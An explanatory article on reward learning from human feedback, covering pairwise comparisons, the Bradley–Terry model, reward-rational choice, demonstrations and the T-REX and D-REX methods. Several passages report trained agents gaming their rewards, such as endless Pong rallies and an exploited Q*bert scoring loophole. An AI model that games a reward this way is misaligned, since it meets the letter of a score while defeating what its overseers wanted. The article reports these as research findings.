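# Kinds of human feedback for reward learning beyond pairwise comparisons

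## What is reward learning, and why go beyond pairwise comparisons?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want a system to do from what they say and do. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives behaviour a higher number the closer it is to what the person wants. An engineer can write this rule by hand for a board game, where winning is easy to define, but most useful tasks are harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would define a well-scrambled egg in those terms. A rule that only roughly captures the task can also fail, because training tends to find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

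So researchers turned to people for the missing information, most often by asking which of two behaviours is better. The answer is called a pairwise comparison. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reports that most large-scale training of language models still relies mainly on these comparisons. But people also give evidence of what they want when they demonstrate, rate, correct, interrupt, rewrite or frown. It is much less settled whether machines can learn from that evidence too, and whether the gain is worth the effort.

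### A robot and a chatbot

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A trajectory is one complete run from start to goal, and a segment is part of a run, such as the two seconds at the edge of the rug. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses each move. The reward in this example depends on three features, or measurable properties of the behaviour: whether the robot stays off the rug, whether it gets the rug dirty, and whether it reaches the goal. Learning the reward function means finding three weights, one for each feature.

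For a chatbot, the language model is the policy and a complete answer is a trajectory. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of several language models. When someone asked who the South African president was, Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Nobody can list all the features that make an answer good, so engineers train a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. This network is called a reward model, and it is a learned approximation of the reward function.

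Training a language model with a reward model takes two phases. In the first, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers adjust the reward model until the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. In the second, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (a method of training by trial and error) changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read the answers in the second phase, which makes the method affordable. In their experiments with games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. They also found that the two phases have to alternate. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, one system learned to play endless rallies in the video game Pong, neither losing nor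 scoring points. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

### From a comparison to a number

Turning "this one is better" into a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers A is

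$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

Suppose the path around the rug has a reward of 2 and the path across it a reward of 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the person should pick the path around the rug about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 raises that to about 95 times, and equal rewards give an even split. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' points to predict how often the stronger one wins.

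The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same preferences as 2 and 1, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A high score means that an answer is probably better than the alternatives, but it isn't evidence that the answer is good.

People differ in how reliably they pick the better option, and the same person is more reliable on some questions than on others. Researchers model this with the rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the difference in reward before it goes into the formula. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. The plain Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1. When β is 5, the person in the rug example picks the better path more than 99 times in 100. β is a crude measure because it combines haste, distraction and the difficulty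 of the question into a single number. Christiano and colleagues found that they also needed to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one option is far better.

With a model of how people choose, a robot can learn by Bayesian updating. It starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function, multiplies each belief by the probability of the observed answer if that candidate were true (the likelihood), and rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot considers two candidates equally probable. In the first, the person cares about the rug, and the path around it is worth 1 more; in the second, the person cares about speed, and the same path is worth 1 less. If the person picks the path around the rug, belief in the first candidate rises from 50% to 73%, and a second answer of the same kind raises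 it to 88%. If the engineer had set β to 5 instead of 1, the first answer alone would have raised it past 99%, even if that answer was a careless click. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that assuming people are more reliable than they are is particularly harmful. In real systems, the candidates form a continuum, and the full calculation is often infeasible. With neural networks, engineers usually keep only the reward function that best fits the answers.

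### Why comparisons became the standard

Comparisons are quick to make, and a small number of them can be enough to teach a complex behavior. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The rater could choose the first clip, choose the second, call them equal or decline to compare, and the software discarded the declined pairs. An answer with three usable values carries at most 1.6 bits, so the human feedback for the backflip totaled less than 180 bytes. The raters were the researchers, who knew the system well, but hired contractors working on other tasks also took only 3 to 5 seconds per answer.

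People can also compare things that they could not produce. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives this as the original reason for collecting preferences, since people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. Similarly, people can judge which of two backflips by a one-legged robot is better, though very few could steer the robot through one.

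To rate an answer 7 out of 10, a rater also needs a private sense of what 7 means and has to keep it consistent over a long session. Two raters may agree on every ranking and still give different numbers. Comparisons avoid this problem, and Christiano and colleagues chose them mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which people found relative judgements easier and varied less when making them. Comparisons can also be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this, along with simplicity, as the reason they remain common.

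### What a comparison leaves out

The most obvious limit of pairwise comparisons is how little information each answer provides. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note that a choice between two options provides at most one bit, which is what one learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Many answers provide less. In the rug example with β at 1, the first answer moves the robot's belief from 50% to 73%, which is only about 0.16 bits. Bıyık and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car whose owner wants it to merge at some speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour. A passenger couldn't tell 24.9 from 25.1, so asking which is better would reveal almost nothing, even though it is in theory the ideal question because the answer would cut the range in half.

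A comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. The person in the PRISM example may have preferred GPT-4's answer because it was correct, because it was longer and more polite, or because it included the advice to check. All of these fit the label equally well, and a reward model that learns to favor length will reward long wrong answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this causal confusion and attribute it to how little information each label contains. The robot example has a milder form of the problem. If both paths end at the goal, the person's choice between them gives no evidence about how much the goal matters.

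A single answer also doesn't show how strong the preference was. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from how often people agree, so 95 choices out of 100 imply a bigger gap than 73. This takes many answers, and the inference can be unreliable. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a near-even split can mean either that two options are close or that the raters did not look hard enough to see the difference, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which. Many datasets now record whether a preference was slight or strong. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the standard method has no principled way to use that information, so engineers have to guess whether a strong preference should count double or triple.

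A pairwise comparison requires two existing behaviours that are similar enough to compare meaningfully. This is easy with a chatbot, which can answer the same prompt twice. A robot in a real kitchen would have to do the job twice from a similar starting point, and one of the runs may be the accident its owner wants to prevent. Kaufmann and colleagues add that starting conditions, and even the task itself, often change from one run to the next.

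Finally, a system that learns only from comparisons misses the information in what people already do. Jeon and colleagues describe people as leaking information about what they want. Someone might shove a robot aside or hit the off switch in a panic, and a neat row of shoes by the door shows that somebody cared enough to line them up. None of these people meant to teach the system or spent extra time doing so.

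Going beyond pairwise comparisons may matter less than it sounds. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* includes an analysis of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people gave preferences, scores and written comments on the same answers. The preferences alone held most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference, and the scores and comments added only a little. This is meaningful evidence, but the test's target was itself a preference, which is what comparisons measure best. According to the survey, a bare choice is not enough for finding the step where an argument goes wrong or conveying a requirement of style. In practice, Lambert lists thumbs-up buttons, marks on particular words and written critiques as alternatives for language models, but remarks that developers do not often use them extensively.

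### How kinds of feedback differ

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions along which feedback varies. Five of them account for most of the distinctions between kinds of feedback, and a household robot can illustrate all five.

Feedback is explicit when the owner presses a rating button and implicit when the owner grimaces. "You were careless with the duster" is absolute, while "that was better than last time" is relative. A remark may concern one instance, such as where the robot put a particular book, or a feature, such as a preference for blue pillows over green ones. It may cover the whole task or only part. The owner may be evaluating what the robot did, instructing it to do something else, describing a general rule, or not addressing the robot at all.

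The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is the least clear of these. Metz and colleagues class spoken comments as implicit because software has to interpret the words before using them, while Kaufmann and colleagues class them as explicit because the speaker means to give feedback. The table classifies feedback by the person's purpose, which is the more useful test because it affects how far to trust the signal. In the table, implicit feedback is behaviour that carries information about the reward but was not meant to teach.

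| Kind of feedback | Explicit or implicit | Absolute or relative | Instance or feature | Whole or part | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | explicit | relative | instance | either | evaluate |
| Rating, thumbs-up | explicit | absolute | instance | usually whole | evaluate |
| Mark on part of an output | explicit | absolute | instance | part | evaluate |
| Demonstration | explicit | absolute | instance | usually whole | instruct |
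| Example of success | explicit | absolute | instance | part (the end state) | instruct |
| Correction | either | relative | instance | either | instruct |
| Takeover | either | relative | instance | part | instruct |
| Edit | either | relative | instance | usually part | instruct |
| Stop | implicit | absolute | instance | whole | none |
| Statement about a feature | explicit | either | feature | either | describe |
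| Gaze | implicit | absolute | instance | part | none |
| Facial expression | implicit | absolute | instance | part | none |
| Brain signal | implicit | absolute | instance | part | none |

Metz and colleagues classify fourteen established types of feedback but do not list takeovers, stops, edits or brain signals as separate types. The row for stops follows Kaufmann and colleagues, and the rows for the other three are based on the definitions. Some placements are debatable. For example, a stop seems absolute, but it can also be read as a preference for standing still over carrying on.

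The remaining four dimensions concern the setting: whether the person volunteered the feedback or answered a request, whether it refers to something the person actually saw, how many answers were possible, and whether it is the only source of reward. The first matters because most chatbot users never click the thumbs-up button, so a click from someone who does probably reflects a stronger reaction than one from a paid rater who has to answer every time.

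Pairwise comparison is the only row in the table that is both relative and evaluative, and the Bradley–Terry formula fits that combination exactly. A person who frowns or grabs the steering wheel isn't comparing two presented options. Before a robot can update its beliefs from such an act, someone has to specify its likelihood, meaning how probable the act would be under each possible reward function. Jeon and colleagues propose deriving this likelihood by treating each act as a choice among the things the person could have done.

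## Can every kind of feedback be read as a choice?

Jeon and colleagues call their proposal reward-rational choice because it assumes that people are more likely to pick options with higher rewards. In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two trajectories the robot has just shown. With most other feedback, the engineer has to work out what else the person could have done. For example, someone who hits the off switch could have left the robot alone, and someone who demonstrates a path could have demonstrated any other.

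### From an act to a belief

The choice set, C, contains the options the person is assumed to have had. A reward function scores trajectories, so it can't directly score an option like the sentence "stay off the rug". The grounding function, ψ, maps each option to the trajectory or trajectories it stands for. A demonstrated trajectory maps to itself, and "stay off the rug" maps to every trajectory that avoids the rug, with equal weight on each.

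The probability that a person whose reward function is R picks option c is then

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, R(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, R(\psi(c')))}$$

The numerator grows exponentially with the reward of the chosen option. The denominator adds up the same quantity for all options, so the probabilities sum to one. If an option stands for several trajectories, R(ψ(c)) is their average reward. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β included.

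The robot uses this probability as the likelihood in a Bayesian update:

$$P(R \mid c) \propto P(c \mid R) \, P(R)$$

Here P(R) is the robot's belief in a reward function before the feedback, and P(R | c) is its belief afterwards.

### The rug example in numbers

Suppose the robot gains 8 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. It can cross the rug in 4 steps, go around it in 6, or stay put and earn 0. The robot considers three hypotheses about what its owner wants:

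| Hypothesis | Across | Around | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the rug is harmless | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B: crossing the rug costs 5 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| C: as B, but the goal is worth nothing | −9 | −6 | 0 |

The owner compares the two paths and prefers the one that goes around. With β at 1, this answer has probability 0.119 under A and 0.953 under B, so a robot that began with even odds on A and B now gives B a probability of 0.889. But both paths end at the goal, so the answer also has probability 0.953 under C, and the robot could never distinguish B from C by repeating the question.

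A demonstration can distinguish between them. If the owner steers the robot around the rug, and the choice set contains all three options, the demonstration has a probability of 0.844 under B and 0.0025 under C. An owner who did not care about the goal would have left the robot where it was. If the robot starts with equal belief in all three hypotheses, it then assigns 88% probability to B, 12% to A and less than 1% to C.

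The demonstration provides more evidence than the comparison only if we assume the owner considered standing still. If the owner thought the task was to show a route to the goal, standing still was never an option, and the demonstration provides exactly as much evidence as the comparison. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. An implicit choice set lets people choose among far more options than anyone could show them, but nobody observes the set, and an engineer who gets it wrong may infer the wrong reward.

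The same reasoning applies to words. Standing still would literally satisfy "stay off the rug", but a person who wanted that would have said "don't move". Suppose the owner can choose between these two instructions and "go to the goal". The owner then says "stay off the rug" with a probability of about 0.51 under B and 0.05 under C, so the instruction suggests that the goal matters even though it doesn't mention the goal. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their formula reproduces a standard model of it.

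As β grows, mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the person always picks an option with the highest reward, so feedback turns into inequalities. Suppose the goal gives a reward of g and crossing the rug carries a penalty of k. The demonstration implies that going around is at least as good as crossing, so g − 6 ≥ g − 4 − k, which means that k is at least 2. It also implies that going around is at least as good as staying put, so g is at least 6. The comparison gives only the first inequality. Inequalities are simple to compute with, but one careless answer can permanently rule out the true reward function.

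### Why this formula?

Psychologists and economists had long used the same exponential rule, and researchers call people who follow it Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Jeon and colleagues add a derivation based on Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. In the derivation, a satisficing person earns on average ε less than the best option would give.

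Many patterns of choice have the same average. To avoid building in anything else about the person, Jeon and colleagues take the pattern with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads the probability as evenly as the condition allows. If p(c) is the probability of option c, the problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

subject to two conditions: the average reward, Σ p(c) R(ψ(c)), must equal the best reward minus ε, and the probabilities must add up to one. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition, β to the first and λ to the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

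$$-\log p(c) - 1 + \beta \, R(\psi(c)) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for p(c) gives exp(β R(ψ(c))) times a constant, and the second condition fixes the constant. The result is the formula above.

The derivation also gives β a meaning, because each value of ε corresponds to one value of β. Under hypothesis B, a person with β = 1 loses about 0.35 on average compared with someone who always goes around, while a person who picks at random (β = 0) loses 1.67. This makes the formula a sensible default when all one knows about a person is the average size of their errors. The derivation does not show whether people spread their errors this way, which is an empirical question.

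### The main kinds of feedback as choices

The table follows Jeon and colleagues, who went through earlier methods and worked out a choice set and a grounding function for each. They invented the marked segment, in the last row, to show how someone could handle a new kind of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | either of the two trajectories shown | that trajectory |
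| Demonstration | any possible trajectory | that trajectory |
| Correction | any push on the robot | the planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Improved trajectory | the robot's version or the improved one | that trajectory |
| Stop | pressing the switch or doing nothing | halting on the spot, or carrying on |
| Instruction in words | any instruction the robot can interpret | all trajectories that fit the words |
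| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | what the robot did, or what the person expected |
| Hand-written reward function | any reward function the designer could have written | the behaviour it produces in the training environment |
| State of a room | any state the room could be in | all the pasts that end in that state |
| Marked segment | any segment of the same length | that segment |

The choice is easy to see in most rows, but harder to see in the state of a room, which nobody produced as feedback, and in a hand-written reward function, which seems to state the reward directly.

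### What a lived-in room reveals

AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) uses the example of someone who comes across an elaborate house of cards. This person doesn't need to be told to be careful, because whoever put in the effort to build it must have cared about it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this into an algorithm. The robot sees the room only once, when it starts work, and assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some number of steps. For each candidate reward function, it calculates how Alice would probably have behaved and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state. It then chooses the reward function that makes the observed state most probable, after adjusting for any prior belief.

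In the rug example, suppose that crossing leaves a footprint and that the owner has chosen once between crossing, going around and staying put. A clean rug then has probability 0.13 under A and 0.96 under B. After three choices, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.88, so the longer the rug has stayed clean, the stronger the evidence that somebody was protecting it. But a clean rug also has probability close to 1 under C, because an owner who stayed on the sofa would have left no footprints either.

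Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds with a simulated Alice. In one, they told the robot only to reach a purple door, and a vase stood in the way. The robot inferred from the intact vase that Alice had avoided breaking it, and walked around. A much simpler rule, which penalises any change to the room, also saved the vase, but it did badly in a room with a moving toy train, where the robot broke the train to stop it moving. In another room, two apples lay in a basket, and the robot using the algorithm started harvesting apples without being told to. In a fourth, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The robot inferred that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep the train going, and it delivered the second one.

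The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whatever she cared about, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked straight through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it spared the vase, because it also considered starting points from which she would have passed it.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been at work. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little about her. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone but underestimates how much she wanted to achieve her goal, because it infers that someone who collected only two apples in a hundred steps didn't want apples very much.

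These experiments demonstrated an idea more than a usable method. Shah and colleagues gave the robot hand-coded features and the exact rules of each grid world, and they call both assumptions unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a later paper, has the system learn the features and addresses more complex tasks, where listing every possible past is infeasible. The reasoning itself is also limited. A robot that infers people's preferences from what they have worked for would never learn that they want oxygen in the air, because they did not put it there.

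### When the designer writes the reward function

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a reward function written by hand, which it calls a proxy reward, is only evidence about what the designer wants. The designer writes it with certain training environments in mind and checks that the robot behaves well in them. The paper therefore assumes that designers are more likely to write proxy rewards that lead to behaviour with higher true reward in those environments.

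Suppose the designer tests the robot in a bare room and writes "8 for the goal, minus 1 per step". Taken literally, this is hypothesis A, in which rugs are harmless. But without a rug in the room, A and B lead to the same behaviour, so a designer who cared about rugs had no reason to mention them. The robot should be as unsure between A and B as it was before. The written reward does count against C, because it sends the robot to a goal that would be worthless under C. When the robot later meets a rug, crossing it is worth 4 under A and −1 under B, while going around is worth 2 under both, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around.

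The full calculation takes a lot of computation because the denominator of the formula covers every reward function the designer could have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of reward functions. The other works out how the proxy would make the robot behave in the training environment, then treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

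*Inverse Reward Design* compared two robots in a grid world called Lavaland. A simulated designer wrote the proxy reward after seeing only dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the proxy literally ended up in the lava more often than one that treated it as evidence and planned for the worst case. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw sensor values for each patch of ground. The advantage shrank when the designer had based the proxy on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

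A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything its designer forgot to mention, even something good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest that the robot should ask the designer instead. They also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops this requirement for the true reward but keeps it for the proxy. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by asking for a separate proxy for each environment and treating every one as evidence about the same true reward. In the rug example, the designer would have to consider rugs only when writing the proxy for the furnished room, not the bare one.

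### The choice of feedback type as evidence

When people can give feedback in several ways, the type they choose is also informative. If someone switches a robot off when they could have nudged it onto another path, they probably didn't think any other path was worth taking. Jeon and colleagues call this meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback, and the more reward they can expect to secure with a type, the more likely they are to pick it. Then they pick an option within that type. The first stage has its own rationality coefficient, β₀.

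Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug, and the owner can either switch it off at the start or push it onto the path around. The owner switches it off. The switch-off alone barely separates B from C, raising the robot's belief in C from 50% to 58%, because standing still beats crossing under both. If the robot also considers that the owner could have pushed it, with β₀ at 1, its belief in C rises to 93%, because under B the push would have been the better choice. Going around is worth 2 under B, and standing still is worth 0.

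Jeon and colleagues tested whether a robot learns more by modelling the meta-choice, the person's choice of which type of feedback to give. They used a grid world with a goal, some lava and a simulated person who could stop the robot or correct its path. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so the best response was to stop the robot. A robot that modelled the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that didn't. In the other layout, the best response was a correction, and the person's choice not to use the off switch was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, modelling the meta-choice lowered the robot's regret, the true reward it lost by acting on what it had learned. The advantage grew as the simulated person chose between feedback types more carefully.

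Jeon and colleagues then gave the robot wrong values of β₀. When the person picked the type of feedback at random and the robot assumed a deliberate choice, its beliefs went badly wrong and its regret was high. When the person chose with at least moderate care, a wrong value distorted the robot's beliefs very little. They conclude that it is safer not to assume a deliberate choice when people are poor at choosing between types.

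This may describe many real users. An owner who always reaches for the off switch because it is the nearest button has given no evidence beyond what justified the first 58%, so a robot that is 93% sure the goal is worthless is much too confident. Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include the effort each type of feedback takes, since people will avoid pushing a heavy robot arm if they can. But every person in these experiments was simulated to follow the formula, so the experiments can't show how often real people choose their type of feedback in this way.

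### Does everything fit?

When Jeon and colleagues submitted the framework to NeurIPS, some reviewers doubted that it changed anyone's understanding of the problem. They changed their minds after a discussion, partly because the framework makes existing methods easier to compare and partly because of meta-choice. The claim of unity is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "a unifying formalism", suggests. Jeon and colleagues write that the formalism "won't apply to *all* types of feedback", and Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, writes that human behaviour can "often" be modelled this way.

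Jeon and colleagues also had to alter some methods to make them fit. They extended the model of stops from a single-move game to a full trajectory, and they reinterpreted reward and punishment as judgements relative to what the person expected. The state of a room needed a more awkward change. Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to a state, whereas the reward-rational version averages the rewards of those pasts and then applies the exponential formula. For a clean rug after one choice, Shah and colleagues' method gives a probability of 0.13 under A and 0.96 under B, while the reward-rational version gives 0.05 and 0.88. Both favour B, but the reward-rational version gives a past in which the owner walked in circles the same weight as a sensible one.

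Ratings fit the framework even less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating as a choice of one score from a range, and grounds every score to the trajectory the person rated. A 2 and a 9 then stand for the same trajectory and have the same reward. The formula therefore makes every score equally probable, and the robot learns nothing from the rating. To learn from ratings, an engineer has to add a rule from outside the framework that links scores to rewards.

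The framework may also fit too much. β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product, so halving all the rewards and doubling β changes no prediction, and neither does reversing the sign of both. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish an owner who wants a clean rug and chooses sensibly from one who wants a dirty rug and reliably picks what they like least. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a general proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can learn both what people want and how rational they are from observation without assumptions about how the two relate.

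Someone who can pick the choice set afterwards has even more freedom and can explain almost any act. If the owner sends the robot across the rug, an engineer who believes in B can always suppose that a chair blocked the way around and that staying put was not allowed. So I would treat the framework as a language for writing down models of feedback. These models can be tested only if the choice set, the grounding function and β are fixed in advance.

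Even pairwise comparisons, the easiest case, can fail such a test. The usual model of preferences depends on the assumption that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards, which Knox (2023) calls "unstudied and unvalidated". For example, the rug robot might head for the goal in one two-step clip and wander away from it in another. Neither clip reaches the goal, so the rewards in each add up to −2, and the formula predicts an even split. Most people would surely prefer the first. Knox proposes that people judge how far a segment departs from the best possible behaviour, which would explain that preference. The person is still making a choice, but summed reward no longer guides it.

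Engineers also change the choice set for convenience. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the framework but treats a demonstration as a series of choices between single actions, each scored by the total reward that can follow from it. The path around the rug then counts as six choices instead of one. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that the set of all possible trajectories is often too large to compute with, and that a single choice can't express a ranking or a demonstration of what to avoid. They use partial orderings instead, in which some trajectories rank above others and many pairs stay unranked. A good demonstration ranks above whatever the robot has done so far, and a bad one ranks below it. They still turn each ordering into a set of Boltzmann-rational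 choices, so their method extends the framework more than it refutes it. They had to relax the assumption about bad demonstrations in one test environment, because the robot's own attempts there could be as bad.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses no model of choice. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, and the robot keeps those that no feedback has ruled out. An owner who says that crossing the rug is worse than three extra steps has ruled out every k of 3 or less. This inference doesn't require a list of what else the owner might have said. The engineer still has to decide which reward functions each piece of feedback rules out, and for a shove or a frown that again requires an assumption about why the person did it.

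## What do demonstrations and examples of success reveal?

Researchers who infer a reward from demonstrations usually assume that the person was trying to do the task well and mostly succeeded. They call this approach inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

### One demonstration, many inequalities

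If the person never makes mistakes, a demonstration turns into inequalities, as in the rug example. Let w be the list of feature weights and Φ(ξ) the features of a trajectory ξ, added up over the whole run. The demonstrated trajectory ξ_D then satisfies

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_D) - \Phi(\xi')\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \xi'$$

A robot that makes ten moves on a grid, choosing from four directions each time, has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible trajectories. A demonstration implies that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as each of the others, which gives about a million inequalities, while a comparison gives one. Most of these inequalities are redundant, because thousands of detours differ from the demonstration in the same few features. Even together, they don't determine the reward function. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations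 via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a reward function that gives zero to everything makes any demonstration optimal.

A demonstration implies that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as the alternatives, but not how the alternatives rank against each other. For example, a driver who always stays in the lane shows that the lane is better than the grass verge or the oncoming traffic, but not which of those two is worse. A car that has to leave the lane needs that information. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that a learned reward can make the expert's behaviour optimal and still give a terrible policy the same score as a much better one.

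Allowing for mistakes doesn't solve this. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use the standard likelihood, which treats a demonstration as a series of choices between actions:

$$P(\xi_D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi_D} \frac{\exp(\beta \, Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta \, Q_R(s,b))}$$

Here Q_R(s,a) is the total reward the person can still collect after taking action a in state s, if they act as well as possible from then on. The product covers only the states the expert visited. Other states affect it only by lowering the value of the actions the expert declined, and this effect soon levels off. With β at 1, if leaving the lane reduces the total reward by 20, the formula predicts that the driver will do it about once in 500 million choices. If it reduces the total by 2,000, the formula predicts that the driver will practically never do it, so no realistic amount of good driving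 could distinguish these two penalties.

### When the demonstrator is limited

Many people can't demonstrate what they want. The 2019 paper on automatically ranked demonstrations notes that someone may do a task well with their own hands but struggle to guide a robot's arm through it or steer the robot by remote control. Others lack the precision or timing, or have a physical impairment. If a learner picks the reward function that makes the demonstration most probable, that function may reward the person's clumsy movements.

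One way to allow for this clumsiness is to lower β, which treats it as random error. This works when the errors go in all directions, but a bad joystick slows everyone in the same way, so the engineer has to restrict the choice set to motions the person could produce. Suppose someone steers a robot arm to a cup in 20 seconds, and the arm could have moved there in 5 or in 40. If the person could have chosen any of these speeds, the demonstration suggests that they wanted the arm to go slower than it could. If the joystick made anything under 20 seconds impossible, the person took the fastest option they had, and the same demonstration suggests that they value speed.

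The engineer often doesn't know what else the person could have done. Another approach is to collect demonstrations of different quality and learn from how they differ.

### Learning more than the teacher can show

In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method that takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give a higher total reward to the better demonstration in each pair, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

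$$L = -\sum_{\xi_i \prec \xi_j} \log \frac{\exp R(\xi_j)}{\exp R(\xi_i) + \exp R(\xi_j)}$$

The sum covers the pairs in which ξ_j ranks above ξ_i. The method can outperform the demonstrator because the network learns what improves from the worst demonstration to the best, and reinforcement learning can extend that trend beyond the best one. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so for most games T-REX cut them into short clips and trained on 6,000 pairs of clips. The clip from the better demonstration never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. Otherwise, the network might have compared the slow opening of a good game with the exciting end of a bad one.

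D-REX, which followed a few months later, needs no ranking from people. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions (behavioural cloning). It then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones and ranks the runs from least to most noisy. If a robot steps on the rug more often as the noise grows, stepping on the rug is probably bad. If something is equally common at every noise level, it probably doesn't matter. The method assumes only that the demonstrator does better than chance and that noise makes the copy worse.

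Both papers tested their methods on Atari video games, using different demonstrations from partly trained AI players for each method. The table shows game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
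| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,122 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' typical performance, because each is the best of three training runs. The enormous Q*bert scores are also weak evidence of how well the methods learned the game. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points, and T-REX found a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge, even though its learned reward tracked the true score poorly. In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

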